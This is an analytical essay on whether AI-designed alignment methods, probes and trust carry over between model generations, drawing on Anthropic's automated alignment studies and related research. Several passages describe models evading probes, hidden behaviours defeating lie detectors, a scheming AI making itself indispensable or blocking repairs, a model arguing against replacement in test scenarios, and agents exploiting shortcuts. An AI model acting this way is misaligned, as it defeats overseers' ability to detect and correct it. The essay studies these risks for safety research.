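Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether solutions were correct. They kept the same two models and allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings but not to add or remove parts.

According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and even the lower score was about double that of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method, which relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, scored 0.75 on mathematics but did harm on coding, where those guesses were poor. It failed on a new kind of task even though the model was the same.

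Testing a method on unfamiliar examples may not reveal this weakness. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Wen and colleagues found that methods built on such patterns could score well even on a test of harder problems from a different source, presumably because the patterns held there too. A developer who relied on that test would discover the shortcut only when the pattern no longer held.

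### The method that did almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4

In a harder test, Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. Its summary calls it the agents' most effective method, so The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production. In the full report, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as "EM Posterior", which had a PGR of 0.78. Their account is probably right, because they ran the test and were more specific. If so, nobody has reported trying the best method on a production model.

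EM Posterior corrects the weak teacher's labels before the strong model learns from them. It works like this:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which response in each pair is better. Use several wordings, put the responses in both orders, and record how strongly the model leans each time.
2. Note how confident the teacher was, how far the strong model leaned on average, how much its answers varied, and whether the two models agreed.
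3. From these features, estimate how often the teacher mislabels pairs of this kind.
4. Combine that estimate with the strong model's leaning to get a probability that each response is the better one.
5. Train the strong model on these probabilities, use its new answers to re-estimate the teacher's mistakes, and update the probabilities. Do this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers response A. On pairs like this one, it picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. If the strong model's leaning gives A only a 30% chance of being better, the corrected probability is

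(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 43%,

and the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model has no leaning and gives A a 50% chance, the result is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 64%,

and the teacher's choice stands. When the strong model has no clear opinions, the method therefore leaves most of the teacher's mistakes in place.

This is roughly what went wrong with Sonnet 4, whose leanings before training were too weak on Anthropic's production data to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for its opinion badly, because they had it answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They also changed the model, data and training system at once, so the test can't separate their effects. Their broader explanation is that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents worked with. Anyone who moves such a method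 to a new setting has to reproduce those features there.

Because the method was understandable to humans, Wen and colleagues could at least see that the first step produced too little information and suggest other ways to do it. They haven't reported whether those alternatives work.

### Methods that held up on larger models

The methods from the August study travelled better. Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and privacy violations, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each test they measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

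share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Each method's combined score was the geometric mean of its scores on three to five tests. With only two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. If it closed none of the gap on one test, it would score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easiest version of a problem.

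For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on another test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then ran a leading method for each failure on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. In both the original and the larger models, the methods also reduced most of the failures in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations that might tempt another to misbehave.

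In these tests, the researchers transferred a method by rerunning it from the beginning on the larger model. About three-quarters of the 1,601 methods built some of their training examples from the model's own answers, so rerunning them produces examples that suit the new model. That probably helps a method work after the transfer.

Having to pass several tests probably also helped. The April agents had worked on a single chat dataset, and Wen and colleagues recommended using more. In the prompt-injection search that used a single test, the winning method didn't carry over even to other tests of the same failure. But the two studies aren't directly comparable. The April method had to transfer from a small open model to a production system, whereas the largest model in these August transfer tests had at most about 33 billion parameters (7 × 4.7 billion).

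### What the mini-papers preserve

People need an accurate description of a method to run it on a new model, and the agents' mini-papers are meant to provide one. Each explains the motivation, cites at least five earlier works, describes the training objective, data and settings, and lists any outside models or test data the method used. The monitor that compared each paper with its code also rejected papers that omitted a detail needed to repeat the work.

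The paper for the best deception method shows what a maintainer would have to work with. The model, Gemma-2-2B, may answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but give a different answer if the user offers a tip for the one they want to hear, or if a document in the prompt names Sydney. The method trains the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. To keep it from learning to contradict everything, the agent wrote pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The agent trained only the network's attention layers, to preserve factual knowledge that it expected to be stored elsewhere.

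These reasons would help a maintainer repair the method. If a later model began "correcting" true statements, the maintainer would look first at the paired prompts. If a new architecture had no attention layers, the maintainer would know that the restriction was meant to protect factual knowledge and could look for another way to protect it. However, the agents write down these reasons before any training, so the reasons are only predictions.

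The best human proposal for the same failure had the same central idea as the agent's method, and its author noted that nothing in it depended on the specific model. The human proposal combined three training terms, while the agent's method mixed six kinds of training example. The agents' methods are growing more complex, and each added part might depend on a quirk of the old model. Wen and colleagues had worried in April that complicated ideas would be harder to reproduce on other models and might fit only the one they came from.

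### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

The test in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 comes closest to the handover between generations that developers have in mind. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, led Opus 4.8 to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

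The winning solution scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. It used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic described it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure.

This was a new search, so it shows how an AI might replace an old method, not whether an old method would still work on a stronger model. The result probably overstates how good the replacement was. The early Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. The 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit, so some of the gain could be luck or overfitting. Anthropic's normal training also has to prevent many problems besides these ten.

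Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops the word "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The gains have not been tested to see whether they last through later training, which is a serious gap because developers keep training a model after correcting its behaviour. The best available evidence on this question comes from safety training that people designed.

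### Whether safety training lasts

Much of this evidence is discouraging because it shows that further training can weaken a model's safeguards and can fail to remove unwanted behaviour. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a review of how models learn in stages, warns that each round of updating may erode what earlier rounds achieved. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that even training on harmless data can weaken safeguards. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which as few as ten malicious examples undid a model's safety training, and another in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately planted, survived later safety training.

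*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found more lasting effects. Plaut trained four open models first to be safe and then to be helpful, using simulated tasks with tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. After the second round, the models kept 84% of the safety advantage that the first round had given them over models trained only to be helpful. But their developers' earlier safety training for chat had not carried over to work with tools. Before Plaut's training, all four models did badly on these tasks, usually acting at once when they should have checked first.

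A developer may also change the later stages of training from one generation to the next, and small changes can have large effects. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied a technique that has a model read many documents about how it should behave before it learns to be an assistant. The researchers invented a shipping business with a charter of rules and had a model read about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit.

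Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally in ordinary conversation, so the difference didn't show there. The type of later training mattered too. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points if the researchers then trained the model on example answers, but only 8 points if they used reinforcement learning without letting it reason first.

AI companies report better results from their own methods. The OpenAI paper *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that training for beneficial traits improved behaviour beyond the areas trained on, and that the gains held when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. But resisting provocation doesn't show that the gains would last through months of further training. Baines and colleagues also cite *Teaching Claude Why*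 (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that some effects of reading such documents last through later training, including reinforcement learning.

### Whether monitors carry over

Some alignment methods monitor a model instead of changing it. A common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether a request is harmful. The probe is itself trained, so people may have to train a new one when the model changes.

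A probe trained on one model sometimes still works on its successors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes trained on four models, unchanged, on two successors of each. Tsatsos measured how often a probe ranked a random unsafe request above a random safe one. On his main test, this figure changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 percentage points.

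The probes kept working even though the successors' internal activity had changed. A probe of this kind measures activity along one direction, and the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Simple geometry suggests that after a turn of θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation, or 82% at 35 degrees. The probes Tsatsos moved to models that had learned from another model's reasoning kept even more, between 88% and 98%. However, on a second set of requests, his probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

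Other probes go out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning made old probes less accurate, and that retraining them recovered most of the loss. Privacy probes lost the most accuracy when the fine-tuning was about privacy, so a probe may be especially likely to fail when developers have just fine-tuned the model on what it measures. The problem is worse when developers train a model to score well on a probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models learned to evade a probe that stayed fixed during training, but probes that the researchers kept updating could still detect the harmful signal.

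Moving a probe between models from different developers is harder, since their internal activity has no shared coordinates. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models and calculated the rotation that best matched one model's activity to the other's. Probes for properties of the request, such as whether it was unsafe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance. Probes for sycophancy did much worse, with one type falling from 0.82 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is partly because the two models don't give in to users on the same questions, so what a probe learns about one model's sycophancy is partly wrong for the other. Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe on the new model if the original examples are still available.

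That advice works only if people can get examples of the behaviour they want to detect. They can easily write harmful requests, but they have no confirmed examples of a new model scheming. Researchers can instead train a model to hide something, but existing lie detectors do badly on such models. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on 31 models and found that they worked better on more capable ones. On models trained to have hidden behaviours, though, one detector's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

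Probes can fail even when the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that probes that worked on short inputs failed on long ones. They had to redesign the probes and train them on more varied data, and the company now uses the results in Gemini.

Developers can also monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This method needs no adjustment for each architecture, but it depends on the reasoning staying informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) notes that with extended training, written reasoning often stops getting more informative or gets less so, and that it is less informative on harder tasks. A monitor that worked well on one generation could therefore work less well on the next, which will have more training and do harder tasks.

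### How often methods would need work

Most upkeep looks routine for faults that people can measure. Developers would run the old recipe on each new model, retrain the probes and repeat the tests, none of which requires understanding why a method works. The August results suggest that this will often be enough, but the Sonnet 4 result shows that it sometimes won't be.

Occasional failures add up if a developer uses many methods. Suppose it relies on 20, and each has a 90% chance of working on the next model after routine upkeep. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 work is

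0.9^20 ≈ 12%,

and on average two of them need a real repair. With four new models a year, that means eight repairs a year. The 90% is invented, since researchers have moved far too few methods to estimate the true figure. Failures would probably also come in clusters, because methods that rely on the same feature of a model will fail together when it disappears. But the developer would need repairs regularly even if each method were quite dependable, and if the methods were opaque, it would have to keep going back to an AI for them or search for replacements.

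Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, using what developers knew about earlier generations. Developers could use these forecasts to decide where to look for faults before they did any harm. The forecasts would be least reliable for scheming, because there is no record of confirmed cases to learn from. The models that endorsed the charter and then chose profit also show that a method can fail while a model's usual conversations look normal. A cautious developer would therefore have to treat every method against scheming as unproven on each new model, however well it seemed to work on the last one.

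## How tightly users are tied to the originating system

A developer that needs several repairs a year from an AI may not need the same AI each time. It might depend on one model, if only the model that produced a method can repair it. It might depend on one company, if any of that company's models could do the repair but no outsider's could. Or it might depend only on AI in general, if any sufficiently capable system could do the repair. People who argue against opaque methods usually assume dependence on one model. If that assumption is wrong, developers are much less likely to be left without a system that can repair the method, but they still can't judge the repairs for themselves.

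### How lock-in builds up

Switching costs are the money or effort a buyer has to spend to change suppliers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), the standard survey of the subject, describes how these costs bind buyers to early choices even when a better supplier comes along. This gives the existing supplier bargaining power, because it knows the buyer can't easily leave.

Suppose a developer relies on company A's AI to maintain one opaque method. To move the work to company B, it would have to pay for B's AI to study the method and then repeat all the safety tests, at a total cost of $30,000. Company A can therefore overcharge by up to $30,000 before leaving becomes cheaper. Once the developer has adopted 20 such methods, the limit is

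20 × $30,000 = $600,000.

The developer would now have more methods to move if it switched away from Company A's AI, even though that AI hasn't become any better at the job. If the methods interact, the work of moving them will grow faster than their number.

Suppliers know in advance that customers will find it hard to switch, so they compete for new customers with low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer note that this early competition can be strong enough to make up for the lack of competition later. While suppliers are still competing for its business, a developer can insist on full records and on tests that other suppliers can run.

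Switching models is already easy in some respects. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, found that several use a shared layer that can connect to more than 100 models. Getting good results from a new model takes more work than connecting to it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its developers couldn't compare a new model fairly until they had adapted their prompts to it. AI might also make switching harder by favouring its own company's services when it writes code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) investigates whether this happens, and whether those early choices persist as the software grows.

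Anthropic's August experiment shows that developers can run an alignment method without the AI that produced it and still depend on that AI for the evidence supporting it. Chen and colleagues banned training data from the research agents or from any larger model, so anyone could run the resulting methods without Claude. But Claude models surveyed the literature, approved the code, and conducted and judged the behavioural audits. A developer that stopped using Claude altogether could keep the methods, but would have to find new auditors and compare their judgements with those of the old ones.

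### When the supplier's conduct is in question

The company that owns an AI can retrain or delete it, but the overseers may hesitate to do either. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), one way people could lose control of AI is that they recognise they should take a system offline but don't, because they depend on it. The system may bring in revenue, or decision-makers may have staked their reputations on it.

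Dependence is a harder problem when a developer relies on the AI for safety. Suppose an AI maintains 20 of a developer's safeguards, and replacing it would take 25 days, during which nobody could repair them. The safety team then finds weak evidence that the AI is scheming and puts the chance at 5%. If the AI did only commercial work, the team would probably push to withdraw it. But because it maintains safeguards, withdrawing it could make the developer's other models more dangerous, so the people who would normally argue for caution have a serious reason to leave it running. Retraining the AI might not solve the problem either, since it could damage the skills that make it a good maintainer.

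This dependence could arise even with an honest AI, but a scheming one would have a reason to encourage it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how an AI might make itself indispensable to people who influence whether it is shut down. An AI that maintains an alignment method could do this by leaving important reasons out of its notes or by designing methods that need frequent attention. Both would be hard to distinguish from carelessness.

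Some evidence suggests that models can resist replacement, at least in tests. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement wouldn't share its values. The model strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical means. This doesn't show that any model has deliberately made people dependent on it.

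### How a developer could lose the system

The most ordinary way to lose access to a model is for its developer to retire it. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), trackers report that the typical lifetime of a model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, to shut down on a single day in October 2026. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Customers can't keep a copy of a hosted model as they could with old software, but its developer can, so retirement threatens outside users far more than it threatens a developer that relies on its own AI.

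Governments can also cut off access, with much less warning. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order covering its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argues that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

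On June 26 the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Customers had been without it for 19 days. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

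Nobody has reported that an alignment method failed because of the withdrawal. But an outside developer that relied on Fable 5 for upkeep would have lost that support overnight, and non-American members of an alignment team inside Anthropic could have lost access to the model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a team that could work with any Claude model would have been able to continue. Switching to a competitor's newest model might have been harder, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW.

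If someone steals the weights, the developer still has its own copy, but the thief can run the model as often as they like and look for ways to defeat the methods it produced. The developer might then have to replace methods that were still working. Someone could also tamper with the weights so that the model did most of its work well but made bad repairs. A digital fingerprint of the stored file would reveal any later change to it, but not tampering from before the developer made the fingerprint.

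The worst case is discovering that the originating system is misaligned. The developer would then have to doubt every method the system had made or repaired, including any whose tests it had helped to design. If people understood the methods, they could review them one by one. If the methods were opaque, people would need help from the system that knew most about them but could not trust its answers. A different AI that could take over would be far more useful here than during a 19-day interruption.

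### What keeping the weights secures

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic also interviews models about their development, use and preferences before retiring them. A developer could use such interviews to ask a model about the methods it had produced.

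A developer can preserve a model without keeping it available. Anthropic says the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it declined to promise the same for other models. Saved weights also wouldn't have helped Anthropic's foreign staff in June, because the obstacle was legal.

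More importantly, a stored model normally keeps no memory of its work, because its weights don't change unless someone trains it further. The agents in the August study began a new session for every attempt and used a memory file to find out what they had already tried. If a developer saved the weights of Claude Opus 4.8 but deleted the memory files, code and logs, the restored model would be a capable researcher with no information about the project, as if Naur's group A had returned to work with no memory of the compiler.

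Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is also weakest when the model is dangerous. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or the AI might smuggle them out, and that Anthropic should break its promise in that case. A developer in that position might have to destroy the only system that could explain its alignment methods.

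### Whether another AI could take over from the records

If the records hold most of what an AI learned, a different AI may be able to continue from them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each received the complete record of the earlier games.

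The newcomers did about as well as the agent that had played throughout. The records contained only what appeared on the screen and what the players did, so the newcomers didn't need their predecessors' reasoning. Newcomers did much worse when each received only a 300-character note from the agent before it. Across six models, between 19% and 48% of what an agent gained from experience was lost. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. On the games where the two strongest models had lost most, writers who could consult the full record recovered 70% and 82% of the loss with notes that were no longer.

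All the agents in a chain were copies of the same model, so this result shows that the original session is replaceable, but not that the original model is. The rules were also simple enough to state in 300 characters. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the raw logs of alignment research as well as the mini-papers, because a failed run that meant nothing to the agent that produced it might help a later agent explain a fault.

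In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted Alibaba's Qwen model at 181 points during programming tasks and had a fresh copy of Qwen, Google's Gemma or Mistral's Devstral finish the work. This table shows how often each succeeded.

| Model taking over | Files only | Files and summary | Files and full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 44.2% | 49.2% |
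| Devstral | 34.3% | 43.6% | 49.2% |

With the full log, both newcomers came within about three points of Qwen continuing its own kind of work, and they typically needed less than half as many steps as without it. But these figures make taking over look easier than it was, because in 61 of the 181 cases the code was already correct and the newcomer only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases that only needed finishing, the newcomers succeeded 14% to 24% of the time with the files alone and 24% to 28% with the most useful records.

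A model that takes over another model's work can do worse when it has more information about that work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had stronger and weaker models from the same company take over each other's programming work. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over from the weaker Haiku 4.5 with its full log, it made up 47% of the difference between their usual success rates. When it received Haiku's edited files but not the log, it made up 64%. For a pair of GPT models, the figures were 36% and 84%. A weaker model's log seems to lead a stronger one to repeat its mistakes. The log helped when Haiku took over from Opus. Haiku kept 50% of Opus's advantage with the log and 28% without it.

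Which record to pass on therefore depends on why the developer is replacing the AI. After an ordinary upgrade, it might be best for the stronger successor to start with the method and its tests and read the old model's reasoning later. A developer that no longer trusts its best model may have to switch to a weaker one. The weaker model would benefit most from the old model's reasoning, but this is also when the developer has the most reason to distrust that reasoning.

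The quality of what the successor inherits matters too. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave coding agents the same task starting from either human developers' code or the agents' own earlier changes. The agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own changes. Two-thirds of the time, the agents' code was already failing tests from earlier tasks. The disadvantage disappeared when the code passed all of those tests and didn't already complete the next task.

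This is more encouraging than what Patel and colleagues found, which was that agents did worse with their own code even after it had passed its tests. Neither study had one model take over from another. But Pan and colleagues' finding suggests it would be sensible to keep every test an alignment method has had to pass and run them all before changing maintainers. The successor would then at least know about the measurable faults it was inheriting.

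### Using a method without knowing why it works

A later model may run an old method well but be unable to repair it. In Liu's games, the weaker models were poor at discovering the rules but good at following them. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, averaged 2.13 points out of 5 in its later games when it had to work from its own experience, and 4.62 when it received the rules.

Research on "skills", written procedures that one AI prepares for itself or others, shows the same difference. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) built a library of procedures from GPT-4o's experience with simulated household tasks. A much smaller Qwen model using the library completed 98.5% of the tasks, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o. The Qwen model didn't have to work out the procedures itself, so its score is no evidence that it could have, or that it could fix them if the tasks changed.

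Procedures can also contain steps that suit only the model that wrote them. *SkillRevise* (2026) found that instructions written by GPT-5.5 helped four other models, but that each did better with instructions revised for it. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that some procedures carried over between companies' models, while others contained workarounds for one model's weaknesses and made other models perform worse. Without the reasons for a method, a successor can't easily tell these steps from the essential ones. It may keep a useless workaround for years, or remove a step that protected against a rare failure.

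A smooth handover to a new AI is therefore weak evidence that a developer no longer depends on the originating system. A better test would be to have the new AI repair a broken method without the originating system's help. If it succeeded only by searching for a replacement from scratch, it would no longer need the reasoning behind the original method, but it would not have recovered that reasoning.

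### Which dependence the evidence supports

The alignment methods published so far show little sign of tying anyone to one model. People can read them, and the agents that made them worked from written records. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 have both run such searches, though Sonnet 5's was only for training data. Opaque methods might be different, because a successor would have nothing to continue from if the reasons for a method were never in the logs or only the original model could understand them. No one has tested this.

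Dependence on one company is more plausible, mainly because of secrecy. The coding experiments suggest that a competitor's model could often continue the work if it had the full logs. To continue work on an alignment method, the competitor's model might also need the model's weights and the company's training system, which developers have strong commercial and security reasons not to share. A developer could keep these in-house by running another company's openly released model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable. Anthropic's April and August experiments used only Claude models as researchers, so they provide no evidence on how well another company's model would do.

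The evidence against dependence on AI in general is much weaker, because in every successful takeover described here, one AI replaced another. Having several suppliers would protect a developer against high prices, model retirements and some government orders, and would make it easier to stop using an AI it had come to suspect. But if the methods were opaque, its staff would understand the new AI's repairs no better than the old one's. They could have one AI check another, but this would help only to the extent that the two made different mistakes.

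## Whether trust can pass from one model generation to the next

A developer may have several AIs that could maintain its alignment methods and still not know whether to trust any of them. This matters most when an AI assesses its own successor, because the successor will then assess the model after it. If the assessment uses a method people can't understand, they can't check it by following the reasoning and can only judge how much to trust the AI that made it.

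### How the reasoning becomes circular

Suppose Agent 1 invents an opaque method for assessing new models, applies it to Agent 2 and reports that Agent 2 isn't scheming. The developer's staff would have to defend their trust in Agent 2 along these lines:

1. We trust Agent 2 because it passed Agent 1's assessment.
2. We trust the assessment because Agent 1, which alone understands the method, tells us that it works.
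3. We trust what Agent 1 tells us because we have good evidence that it is honest and competent.

Whether the argument is circular depends on where that evidence about Agent 1 comes from. If people tested Agent 1 themselves, with methods they understood, the argument isn't circular. Trust then has a firm starting point, and the worry is how much of it remains justified after each new generation. But if Agent 1 helped design the tests it passed, or if the main reason for thinking it honest is that an earlier model from the same family aligned it using another opaque method, the evidence depends on what it is supposed to support.

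The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe starts as a chain of trust, because people must satisfy themselves that Agent 0 isn't scheming. It could become circular without anyone deciding that it should, if each generation wrote a few more of the tests and people understood fewer of them, until all the evidence about the current model came from earlier models.

### Why a source cannot establish its own reliability

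Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid, who thought in the eighteenth century that using reason to prove reason reliable was like asking a man whether he was honest, a question an honest man and a liar would both answer with yes.

William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) explains the problem with using a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. You look out of the window and believe you see a goldfinch. Someone checking whether your eyesight is reliable could look too, but would then be relying on eyesight. If they set up a camera, somebody would still have to look at the photographs. People can compile a list of correct sightings, however long, only by trusting their senses. An argument from that list to the reliability of the senses isn't circular in the usual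 way, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. But nobody who doubted the conclusion could accept the premises. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on that source.

Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne illustrates the fault. Roxanne doesn't know whether her petrol gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge was right, because it read "full" and the tank was full. After doing this on many days, she has recorded no errors and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

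Roxanne's gauge would have earned the same perfect record even if it were broken. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses this kind of reasoning as "no-lose" epistemology, because the investigation could support the gauge but never count against it. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic* suggests that Roxanne needs a dipstick. The dipstick doesn't have to be more accurate than the gauge, but it must be able to give a different reading.

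Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that, before any assessment, the developer gives Agent 2 an 80% chance of being sound. Agent 1 would approve 99% of sound successors, but it has a blind spot and would also approve 99% of flawed ones. After Agent 1 approves, the chance that Agent 2 is sound is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 80%,

exactly what it was before. Now suppose the developer has a cruder test, unconnected with Agent 1, which passes 95% of sound models and 30% of flawed ones. If Agent 2 passes that, the chance becomes

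(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 93%.

The cruder test is slightly worse than Agent 1 at recognising sound models and misses almost a third of the flawed ones, but it is useful because a flawed model is less likely to pass.

Supporters of deference can reasonably reply that everyone already trusts their senses and memory without independent proof. Alston thought that if perception is reliable, a person can justifiably believe so based on its record, even if the reasoning is circular. Similarly, if Agent 1 is sound, people who rely on its assurances will do well. But Alston saw that believers in crystal balls could argue the same way, and that people who ask about reliability want to know which sources deserve trust. People also have no substitute for perception, whereas developers can still choose whether to let AI become a basic source of beliefs about alignment.

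The circularity is most serious when someone has a reason to doubt the source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common diagnosis is that a source can't remove a specific doubt about itself, because the doubt also applies to anything it offers in its defence. If a safety team finds weak evidence that Agent 1 is scheming, a convincing explanation from Agent 1 shouldn't reassure them much.

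### What ten handovers do to trust

Even if people start with good evidence about Agent 0, trust can wear away as the chain gets longer. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of being sound and nobody ever repairs a mistake. After ten handovers, the chance that the latest generation is sound is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

After 50 it is about 0.08. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates.

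The result changes a great deal if flaws can be put right. Suppose that whenever a generation is flawed, there is a 20% chance that the next handover corrects the problem. The chance of a sound model then changes at each handover according to

new chance = 0.95 × old chance + 0.2 × (1 − old chance).

After ten handovers it is about 0.81, and it barely falls after that. New flaws and repairs balance at

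0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.80.

Much of the disagreement about deference is about whether this repair happens. Greenblatt's Basin of Good Deference is in effect a claim that it happens at a high enough rate once the first AIs are good enough. Gillen expects the repairs to stop when developers can no longer see the faults.

The 0.81 is the chance that the tenth handover leaves a sound model, but the chance that all ten left sound models is still 0.60. The lower figure is the relevant one if a flawed generation could do irreversible harm while it was in charge, because later repairs wouldn't undo that harm.

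The 20% would also depend on the type of flaw. A model that honestly misjudges evidence might still build a successor that detects the mistake, but a scheming model would have a reason to prevent the repair. The rate could therefore be close to zero for the flaws that matter most.

Preventing flaws may be a better use of effort than repairing them. To hold the long-run figure at 0.95 while 5% of handovers introduce a flaw, developers would have to correct 95% of flawed generations at the next handover. They could reach the same figure with the original 20% repair rate if only 1% of handovers introduced a flaw.

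Repair also requires noticing that something is wrong, and in practice this will often be the job of an automated check that approves or rejects each update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such a check must handle every possible program and always reach a decision, it can't both approve every update that is an improvement and reject every one that isn't. The proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the check doesn't help.

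This is a worst case, and developers can tolerate part of it. A check that rejected every update would never let a bad one through, and a cautious developer might accept a check that rejected many good models. Another result from Moser and colleagues is more worrying for a long series of handovers. They constructed a series of updates in which the score on a limited test rises every time while the true quality falls every time. This could happen if, say, an audit covered only each new model's first day of work, and each generation behaved better on that day and worse afterward. The developer would see the score improve with every update and have no reason to repair anything.

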